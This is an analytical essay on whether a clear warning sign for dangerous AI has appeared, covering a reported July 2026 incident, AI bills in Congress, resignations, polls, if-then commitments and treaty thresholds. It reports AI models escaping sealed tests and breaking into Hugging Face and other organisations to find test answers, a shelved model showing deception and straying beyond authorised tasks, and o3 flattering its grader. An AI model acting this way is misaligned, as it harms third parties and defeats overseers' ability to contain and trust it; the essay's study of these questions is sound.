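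Governments followed in November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain and acknowledged that the most capable AI might do catastrophic harm. Each minister who signed knew that the others had signed, and this was perhaps the closest governments have come to common knowledge of the danger. But the declaration did not oblige anyone to act, and the concern faded. At the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint statement, and the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Yudkowsky did not discuss the possibility that people could gain common knowledge of a danger and then lose it.

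Some AI leaders have behaved as Yudkowsky expected. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." In July 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an article in the same newspaper urging optimism. As quoted in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #78*, he objected mainly to the proposed remedy, writing that the belief that only an extreme concentration of power is safe "seems dangerous".

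On the whole, though, this prediction has done badly. At the end of November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a call for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The heads of the leading companies now admit the danger and keep building, a combination that is not in the essay. This causes another problem, because people tend to discount warnings about a product from someone who sells it.

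### The July 2026 incident

That problem came up immediately. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a sealed test and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face had announced the attack five days earlier without knowing whose AI was behind it. The models were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to do this. According to the Center for AI Safety, they were outside the test for several days before OpenAI noticed. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that several Claude models had left supposedly sealed tests and entered the systems of three organisations, as early as April. The damage seems to have been limited in all these cases.

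Nate Soares and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation both called the incident a "warning shot", and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, called it a wake-up call. Soares told the Associated Press that people should take it as a warning not to make the models smarter, and that holding back would probably need worldwide cooperation (*OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, ABC News, 2026). Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers consider it the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

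John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, played down the disclosure. He told the Associated Press that people have launched cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the abilities that help a model attack also help it defend. He added that the disclosure suited OpenAI, which needed to raise money before selling shares to the public. He said OpenAI has always described its models as dangerous, and that investors take this to mean the models are powerful.

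His first point is true, but it omits the unusual part, that the models chose a target nobody had given them. The point about money is a good reason to be wary of how OpenAI describes its own models. But OpenAI is not the only source for the break-in, because Hugging Face had already announced it and reported it to the police. A company preparing to sell shares also has good reasons not to admit to breaking into someone else's computers.

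Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety contractor for OpenAI, blamed poor engineering. She told Booth that the test had never been properly sealed off, and that nuclear plants physically disconnect their important systems from the internet. Her account is compatible with Soares's, since poor containment and an AI that tries to get out can both contribute, but it suggests a much easier remedy than a treaty.

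In *The Hugging Face Incident*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, conceded several points to the sceptics. He granted that OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, and that AIs had been finding odd ways to cheat on tests for years. To the defence that the models were only trying to do what OpenAI had asked, he answered that misalignment was always going to look like that. In the best-known thought experiment on the subject, an AI that kills everyone by turning the world into paperclips is also doing what it was told, which was to make as many paperclips as possible.

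Alexander calls the incident a textbook case of what *AI 2027* had described. The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted that companies would train AI to complete long tasks, and that the AI would come to pursue success at the task more than its makers intended. The prediction came before the evidence, but it was not very risky because, as Alexander says, cheating on tests was already familiar. He also cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control. Hammond puts the July models in the first group.

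All these people agree on the main facts but disagree about what they mean, as Yudkowsky predicted. The incident is a very good example of an ambiguous warning sign.

Some warning signs never become public. An OpenAI employee told Booth, on condition of anonymity, that the Hugging Face breach looked like a big warning shot from outside but that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company. The day before the disclosure, OpenAI had revealed that it shut down another internal model after realising that the model had escaped its sandbox. The staff were getting used to such incidents, much as Gwern's account of normalized deviance would suggest. OpenAI was not legally required to disclose the Hugging Face breach. According to Booth, the new laws in California and New York require a report only if an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than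 $1 billion in property damage. Outsiders have seen far more than they would have in the Hiroshima scenario that Yudkowsky thought quite possible, but they still depend a good deal on what companies decide to tell them.

### What Congress did

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills. Alexander thought it too soon to say that the breach had produced them, and the history of one, the FRONTIER Act, supports his caution. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. They took the FRONTIER Act from that draft, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

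The FRONTIER Act would require large AI developers to undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. It would also let the government suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), fines could reach $10 million a day for each violation, and the government would bear the burden of justifying a suspension. The original version would have barred states from adding new obligations on the matters it covers.

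Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the department could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model does something risky that its developer did not intend.

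The bill would apparently not have covered the July breach, although that description seems to fit it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), a reportable incident must happen outside structured testing, and the bill covers only systems a company offers to others. The breach began inside a test, and one of the two models involved was not yet on sale. The FRONTIER Act, which mentions internal use, would come closer to covering it.

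The clearest effect of the Hugging Face breach on legislation came in August. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, wanted to add rules about containing models to the FRONTIER Act in response. He also wanted a committee to take up the bill in September.

Neither bill had become law by early December. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, although Lieu, who had just won the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, which would let states keep stricter laws. A week later, the text had not appeared and Obernolte had not formally joined the bill.

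*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two stronger proposals from the first days of December, a draft SAFE AI Act with sponsors from both parties and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. These two and the revised FRONTIER Act would all set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would turn the Trump administration's current practice into law. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

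This is a mixed result for the law of continued failure. A government that refused to sign a joint statement in Paris was vetting models before release less than two years later, and members of Congress had moved from general worry to detailed bills. But more than four months after the breach, Congress had passed none of them. A kill switch also would not do what Soares asked for, because it lets officials stop a system that is already causing trouble but allows companies to keep building stronger ones. Treaty advocates can call that the wrong lesson, as A5 predicts, while people who accept R4 can call it the right one, since they argue that engineers and governments find faults and fix them.

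### Resignations and open letters

On 28 July more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Center for AI Safety reports that the signatories think some companies may be close to fully automating AI research, and fear that AI would then improve too fast for people to oversee. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate slowdown. Yudkowsky had predicted that just before the end, AGI would still look enormously difficult and far away to the average machine learning researcher. The signatories are a self-selected group, not average researchers, but in 2017 it would have been hard to find nearly as many people with these views inside the companies.

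In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). The same newsletter quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary.

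Each of these departures seems to have made the next a little easier, which looks much more like Grace's account of the smoky room than Yudkowsky's. By 8 October Yoshua Bengio was urging everyone at the leading companies who cared about safety to leave too.

Hubinger's two judgements help explain why such people do not produce an agreed sign. A person can consistently think that today's models are fairly safe and that later ones may kill everyone, since A1 and A2 more or less imply this. But worried listeners will remember the 10% and calm ones will remember "low-risk".

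### Polls and data centres

Public opinion moved most in 2023. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. ChatGPT is the obvious explanation. In 2025 the share was still 50%.

Polls taken in 2026 used a different question. A survey published in June, before the Hugging Face breach, found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, after the breach and the first resignations, the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published the poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Because a majority already held this view in June, neither event can have created it. Hashim and colleagues also mention a poll by their own publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

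None of this shows what people are afraid of. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because of jobs, fraud or schoolwork without ever considering superintelligence. The AI-related questions put to American voters have nearly always been about data centres. On 3 November, voters sided against the industry in almost all of 41 local measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

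The movement had been growing for months. On 18 July, two days after Hugging Face's announcement and three days before OpenAI's, Humans First organised 142 protests in 42 states. Humans First is a conservative group that wants each community to decide for itself and does not support a state or national ban. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year halt to large new data centres.

Yudkowsky wrote that any general panic would be badly reasoned, would have nothing to do with how near AGI really was, would start with a Hollywood film, and would focus on relatively trivial dangers. To someone who fears extinction, the last part was a good guess, because the largest popular movement about AI opposes data centres and is not about extinction. The rest fits poorly. The voters in this movement are not panicking, and a household that worries about its electricity bill is not reasoning badly.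 No film prompted their anger. It is also connected to progress in AI, since companies build the data centres to train and run stronger models.

MIRI's plan also depends on controlling data centres, so a treaty advocate might still be pleased with the result. But a town that turns away a data centre does not stop a company from building it elsewhere, and a government may find it harder to check what the chips are doing if they have moved abroad.

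### A bet on a warning shot

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, tried to define in advance what would count as a warning shot. By spring 2023, his question, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, was open on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet with play money. Bettors at one point put the chance of "yes" at 18%.

The definition requires a single event to make several major AI organisations change direction sharply at about the same time and put much more effort into alignment. At least two must come from a list of six, although the wording elsewhere is "more than 2": OpenAI, DeepMind, Google, Meta's AI research group, Microsoft and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. A series of smaller events that slowly changes people's attitudes does not count. Gao kept the right to settle unclear cases.

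For example, an early dispute under the question concerned OpenAI's GPT-4. Testers had found that the model told a human worker it had poor eyesight so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. OpenAI had also spent eight months on the model before releasing it. One participant suggested that this delay might count as taking alignment more seriously. Another replied that it only continued a gradual trend, that no single event had caused it, and that no other laboratory had suddenly changed course.

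The Hugging Face breach, three months before the deadline, is the strongest case for answering "yes". Many people called it a warning shot, which meets part of Gao's definition. But the open letter a week later came from employees, not companies. Anthropic searched its records because of the breach, but it is not on the list. Altman and Brockman published their call for limits almost six weeks after the deadline. None of these events is evidence that a second listed organisation turned sharply towards alignment because of what happened in July, so "no" is the better answer on Gao's definition.

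A "no" is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Suppose his view gave that answer a 95% chance and the market gave it 82%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95/0.82, or about 1.16, which would raise someone's confidence in his view from 50% to just under 54%. The definition also excludes the gradual growth in concern that Grace expects, through many small events that add up. If she is right about how societies respond to danger, Gao's question could come out "no" every time even if the response was going quite well.

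### Has the alarm rung?

There is a decent case that the alarm has, in effect, gone off. Yudkowsky said that people would never, before the end, be able to talk about AGI as imminent, and act on it, without fear of looking stupid or frightened. In 2026 company heads, senators, MPs and more than a thousand AI company employees talk that way in public. At the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, more than 200 participants adopted a declaration that supports efforts towards a coordinated slowdown. It is hard to believe that embarrassment still holds back an AI researcher who wants to work on alignment. On this reading there was no single alarm, but people have largely lost the fear of looking foolish that an alarm was meant to remove.

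There is also a decent case that these events are only more disputed evidence. Experts interpret the July breach in at least three ways. Congress has passed nothing, the British government declined to support a ban, and the clearest votes about AI have been about electricity and water. Companies have kept releasing stronger models. Well-informed people still give dates for AGI that are decades apart, and the events of 2026 have not brought them to agreement.

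Much of this disagreement goes away if one asks which action the alarm is supposed to permit. Yudkowsky's test for readers left that action open and called it "policy P". In 2017 his P was research on alignment, and the alarm has rung for that, well before any AGI. It seems to be ringing now for audits, incident reports and government checks before release, since politicians of both American parties put their names to such rules without ridicule. It has not rung for a worldwide halt, because a minister who proposed one could not count on other ministers to think it sensible.

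The essay was wrong about the policy it was written for, because opinion shifted in favor of that policy without an unmistakable sign. It is still right about the halt that treaty advocates now use it to support. The advocates are therefore relying on an argument that has already failed once, and their critics have to explain why a halt should not wait for the kind of sign that Yudkowsky said would never come.

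### What depends on the date of AGI

Yudkowsky said that no undeniable, socially accepted sign would appear ten, five or two years before AGI. Whether he was right depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2028, the years to check are 2018, 2023 and 2026. There was no such sign in 2018, and people disagreed about ChatGPT in 2023 and Hugging Face in 2026, so his prediction would have held up well. If AGI arrives in 2036, the ten-year mark is 2026 and the other two are still to come. If it arrives in 2050, all three are still to come, and the events of 2026 are almost no evidence about them.

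His account of the period just before AGI has the same difficulty. He expected that calling AGI ten years off would become acceptable only "very soon before the end", if at all, and it is acceptable in 2026. If AGI arrives within a couple of years, he described the situation accurately nine years ahead. If it arrives in 2040, respectable people were calling it ten years off at least fourteen years early, which left time to act, and his advice not to count on a usable warning was mistaken. The essay's record therefore looks best to people who already expect AGI soon.

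It is also too early to say whether the July breach showed a larger danger. If later models do much worse, people will say that July was the moment to act. If engineers learn to contain and correct them, the breach will look like an early accident with a new technology. Yudkowsky wrote that he could not recall ever leaving a building for a fire alarm and finding a real fire, but he still thought it right to leave. MIRI's halt would be a much longer disruption, since it might last for decades and leaving a building takes five minutes.

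## Thresholds agreed in advance as a substitute alarm

People have to design fire alarms, and Grace suggested that they could design one for AI. If they succeeded, A4 would matter much less, because governments would already have agreed on what to do and would not have to agree about the danger while it was unfolding.

For a threshold to work as an alarm, people must be able to measure it, and they must agree beforehand on what crossing it means and how they will respond. It must also be crossed early enough for them to finish responding. An office smoke detector meets these conditions, mostly because fire officers have seen many buildings burn and know roughly how many minutes people have to get out, but nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligence.

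Yudkowsky raised this problem in 2017. He complained that people who wanted to wait had not named a convincing alarm or said how much time it would leave. He expected that if one of them did name an event, the next would name a different one. Researchers, companies and campaigners have since named quite a few such events.

### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, set out the general idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or government promises to have certain protections in place if an AI model gains a stated ability, and to delay the model if they are not ready. In Karnofsky's main example, if a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, ordinary users must be unable to get that help from it.

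People can sign up to such thresholds without agreeing that the danger is near, because they only have to agree that certain situations would call for certain protections. Suppose the protections impose a burden of 5, on a scale where a catastrophe does harm of 100. A sceptic who gives the ability that triggers them a 2% chance of appearing expects a burden of 0.1, and may well sign just to end the argument. Someone who gives it a 60% chance expects a burden of 3 and thinks that well worthwhile.

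But the sceptic's expected loss stays small only while the threshold looks far away. Once a model crosses it, the loss is the full 5, and the sceptic has a strong motive to look for a way out in the wording. If-then commitments are therefore easiest to get early and become hardest to keep when the threshold is crossed.

By the time Karnofsky wrote, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a possible test for such a framework. Testers ask novices to simulate a central sequence of steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. A follow-up, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024), proposes six abilities that might deserve commitments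 in advance.

Agreed thresholds work as an alarm only if the tests are good. In a call for research proposals, Open Philanthropy warned that tests of AI abilities were not on track to play the role people expected of them. If testers miss an ability, the alarm does not go off and people feel reassured, which may be worse than having no alarm.

### A treaty that takes effect later

States could make the same kind of promise to one another. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, proposed this in TIME in November 2024. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for governments to sign now and commit to halting unsafe training once AI comes too close to escaping human control. The group built on a paper in *Science* in which Hinton, Bengio and others recommended if-then commitments.

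The group wanted the AI safety institutes set up by Britain, the United States, China and other countries to decide how close is too close. One reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* on the Effective Altruism Forum found this exasperating, because the article promised a solution and then left the crucial details to the institutes.

The complaint is fair, but delegation would give ministers a shared signal, which the students in the smoky room lacked. If the institutes ruled that AI had come too close, every minister would hear the ruling and know that the others had heard it. But the institutes would have to rule on disputed evidence, while the governments that pay for them were hoping for a particular answer. Britain and the United States have both since removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

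The group later made the scheme more definite. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals and recommends a threshold of computing power above which developers would face strict oversight, including audits. A network of institutes could then order a pause. According to the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the trigger for a pause is a finding that the risks "have become unacceptable", so a pause would still depend on a judgement even after the threshold was crossed.

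A commenter on LessWrong asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there. MIRI's treaty drafters object on similar grounds. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk for the research group FAR.AI, MIRI's Aaron Scher said that nobody knows where the line is, and that this is the reason to stop now or fairly soon.

Suppose a halt takes a year to carry out, and AI becomes dangerous once it can do tasks that take a person 2,000 hours. If the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, as METR's recent measurements suggest, it will double three times during that year, so the trigger has to be set at 250 hours. If the danger might instead begin anywhere between 200 and 2,000 hours, a careful drafter has to work back from 200 and set the trigger at 25 hours.

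By Cotra's forecast, the best models have already passed 25 hours, which is more than METR can measure reliably. A treaty with that trigger would therefore probably take effect as soon as governments signed it. Someone confident that the danger starts at 20,000 hours would set the trigger at 2,500 hours and have a few years before the treaty took effect. So the choice between a conditional treaty and an immediate one depends largely on A3, and a drafter who takes A3 seriously ends up close to MIRI's position.

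### What companies did at their own thresholds

Companies have had to act on their thresholds at least twice. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections that includes filters against dangerous answers and better security against theft of the model. Anthropic meant these protections for models that could substantially help people with a basic technical education make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but it said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models, so it turned the protections on as a precaution.

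OpenAI used almost the same words fifteen months later. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it "cannot rule out" that a forthcoming model called Astra had "Critical" cyber abilities. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that this is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on difficult targets when given only a general goal. No earlier OpenAI model had gone beyond the level below, "High".

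OpenAI isolated its test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every run in which the model worked on its own. It halted any work on Astra that could not meet these conditions. *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that this paused only some of the company's internal development. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI described plans to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring of models' written reasoning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to be classified at that level, and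 set out the safeguards for releasing it.

This is a better result than a cynic would have predicted. A company with billions of dollars at stake restricted its best model because of a capability no one had yet proved it had. Further testing settled the question after 25 days.

The response was still far from a halt. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, said the company would not continue to develop a model that remained at Critical after it had applied its protections. That leaves OpenAI considerable latitude, because it judges for itself whether the protections are good enough. It was also rewriting the framework in the same month that it announced Astra might have reached the top level. OpenAI may have had excellent reasons, since people often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to use it, but a company that can change a rule at the moment the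 rule applies has not really fixed its response in advance.

The threshold also had little to do with the event that alarmed the public. In the three weeks before the August announcement, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments at least three times, including in the Hugging Face breach. An escape does not by itself put a model at the Critical level, which depends on the model's ability rather than its actions.

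A model's conduct played a larger part in a decision the following month. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

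The shelving of GPT-6.1 is the more interesting case for a treaty advocate, because OpenAI gave up a planned release over a model's behaviour. But outsiders don't know what result would have been good enough, or how the next model achieved it. The experiment on OpenAI's o3 showed that a model can be honest mainly because it expects its grader to reward honesty. Such a model could pass an alignment test for the wrong reason.

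### How "cannot rule out" brings back the smoke

When Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they could not rule something out, they were describing the limits of their knowledge. A tester can show that a model has an ability by getting it to perform the task, but showing that it lacks the ability is much harder, because a better prompt or better tools might have brought it out.

Suppose testers run the novice experiment with 20 people in each group, and 2 succeed without the model (10%) and 5 with it (25%). With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 38. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether the model more than doubles a novice's chances or the difference is noise, so the result is smoke in Yudkowsky's sense.

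Once a threshold is set, the question becomes how sure the testers have to be that the model has crossed it, rather than whether the model is dangerous. A 5% chance and a 50% chance both fit the words "cannot rule out", so two companies with the same results could act differently and each say it had kept its promise.

Anthropic and OpenAI both decided that doubt was enough, as a worried outsider would want, but the decision was fairly easy because they were only adding filters, security and monitoring. A worldwide halt would cost vastly more, and governments would fight over the same three words, since countries with leading companies would ask for proof and those behind would accept suspicion. More drastic responses require clearer signs, which governments will not get, according to A4.

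### Perplexity

A threshold would be harder to dispute if it were a single number that anybody could compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). He argued that the many techniques in modern AI mostly draw on the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict a huge body of text, and that companies should therefore track how well their systems predict.

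At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every fragment that could come next, usually a word or part of one. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same perplexity as a choice between two equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

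OpenAI measures this on computer code kept out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the main figures from Pachocki's essay. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Between those points, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the typical probability that the model gave to the right fragment rose from about 37% to about 47%. That sounds like a small improvement for so large a change in what the models could do.

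In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI also said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, and that this had hurt it competitively. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check on the companies or what would happen to one that broke the rules.

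Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He thanked Pachocki, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit.

Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Kaplan's index of overall ability, a difference that arose entirely in the later stage.

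Loss is also easy to game. Each company measures it on its own private code, so nobody can compare the companies' numbers, and a company could make its model look weaker by testing it on code that is harder to predict. A cap on the first stage of training would also push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be the more dangerous path. The o3 experiment gives some support for that worry, since o3 sided more and more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on.

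OpenAI's record supports the first of these objections. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came almost three years apart but differ little in loss. If companies had agreed in 2023 to go only slightly beyond GPT-4, they could have released GPT-5.2 without breaking the agreement. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurements, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. OpenAI admits that it held back only a small amount of code for the test.

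Loss could still be a useful threshold. It has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit on it would have caught the latest advances. It may also be a better measure than computing power, which MIRI's treaty uses. Mowshowitz quotes someone from METR who thinks so, because much of the recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after two years a training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that would previously have needed nine times as many. The treaty also restricts some kinds of research, which would slow these gains.

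A sensible agreement would probably combine several measures, so that a company avoiding one limit would run into another. It would also need someone to check them. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan suggests that outside evaluators should work inside the companies, as METR did for three months at Anthropic.

### How much of Yudkowsky's objection is left

Pachocki proposed a warning sign on 22 November, and twelve days later Kaplan published three flaws in it. Yudkowsky predicted roughly this. But such disagreement matters less than he supposed, because an alarm does not have to be the best possible sign. Countries agreed that red means stop without first proving that no other colour would do. If the main companies and governments all adopted one imperfect measure, each would know how the others would interpret crossing its threshold, which is most of what an alarm is for.

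His demand to know how much time would be left still has no answer. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's curve, in a comment Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If nobody could predict that models would begin solving open mathematical problems at 0.76, nobody can say what they will be able to do at 0.70. Companies can set a limit there, but they do not know whether the danger starts just beyond it or some way before it.

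Altman and Brockman would deal with this by moving in steps and checking the safeguards at each one. That should work if each new model is only a little harder to monitor than the last, as people who accept R4 expect. It would fail if a model could one day fool the monitors that had been good enough for its predecessor, as A2 implies.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, tries to get round the lack of agreed thresholds by asking what commitments people would have written in 2020. It imagines a promise to pause under several conditions, including AI behaving deceptively or pretending to share its makers' aims. The post argues that models have now met or nearly met all of these conditions, so companies should pause. But this list was written after the events, and one actually written in 2020 would probably include things that have not happened. Still, anyone who would have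 called such deception a reason to stop in 2020, but does not now, ought to be able to explain what changed their mind.

Governments are further behind than the companies. On 7 August 2026 a minister in any country could read that OpenAI could not rule out a critical danger in its next model. OpenAI had promised to take certain steps in that event, and it took most of them. No government had promised another that it would do anything, so the announcement gave ministers no reason to expect action from each other. A first conditional treaty could require much less than a halt, perhaps only that its members meet within a week of such an announcement and let each other's experts see the test results.

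## Observations that would count against the advocates

A threshold commits a company or a government to act if a stated thing happens. Treaty advocates could similarly commit to worrying less if they saw certain evidence, and write down what that evidence would be. They have written much more about when a ban could end, but a ban could end without their having been wrong to want it. If researchers solved alignment in 2050, for example, that wouldn't show that a ban was a mistake in 2026. Testing the advocates' claims now requires asking what evidence could appear before any superintelligence exists that should lower confidence in each claim.

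The advocates claim that today's methods would give a superintelligence lethal aims (A1), that people will have no chance to correct it along the way (A2), that people will not agree on the signs (A4), and that governments should therefore halt its development (A7).

### What would end a ban

The best-known conditions are in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit building superintelligence until most scientists agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports it.

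Pollsters could check public support within weeks. The institute's own polling found 64% in favour of the statement and 5% in favour of the status quo, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Surveys could also track scientific opinion. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites one from 2023 in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction if machines come to outperform people at everything. If that share fell to 3%, most people would say that scientists broadly agreed, but the signatories don't specify what figure would be enough or who would decide.

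A4 creates a bigger difficulty. If experts will argue about evidence of danger until the end, they will presumably argue about evidence of safety too, and a ban that waits for consensus will be permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor would let a liberal state restrict AI only if reasonable people could not reject the beliefs behind the restriction. The signatories would lift a ban only if scientists broadly accepted that superintelligence was safe. Each side sets the other a standard of proof that is almost impossible to meet if A4 is true.

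Some advocates doubt that anyone could honestly meet the safety condition. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, was asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking whether superintelligence can be safe and answered, "I hope so, but I fear maybe not." The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that superintelligence cannot be controlled, because control would require people to explain and predict its choices and to verify those explanations. If he is right, a ban written as temporary would be permanent.

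MIRI suggests conditions for building superintelligence that could be met gradually. Alignment researchers might first need to have spent several years successfully solving the problems they set themselves. Experts would have to agree that the methods work on superintelligence, states would need strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project would have to do the building under worldwide monitoring. Outsiders could judge the researchers' track record fairly well, since they can see whether a fix holds up.

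Yudkowsky and Soares put no such conditions into the treaty they drafted for readers of their book. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in the online supplement, would last indefinitely, with a review conference every three years, and any single member could block an amendment. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that states can agree to stop without agreeing on what comes afterwards. In the MIRI team's version, described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an Executive Council can amend the treaty by consensus. Its only initial members would be the United States and China, so those two governments could end the ban together.

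In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* Yudkowsky and Soares answer no. Their way out is to use the time to make people much more intelligent through biotechnology, until researchers are good enough to get superintelligence right on the first attempt. This condition would be odd to check, because people of ordinary intelligence would have to decide when the others had become intelligent enough.

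The advocates would probably not accept the institute's consensus. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* says that people cannot tell right solutions to the alignment problem from wrong ones, which Kraus calls a rather bold claim. MIRI might therefore still warn a government that had met both of the institute's conditions that it was about to kill everyone.

### What would show that the aims are not lethal

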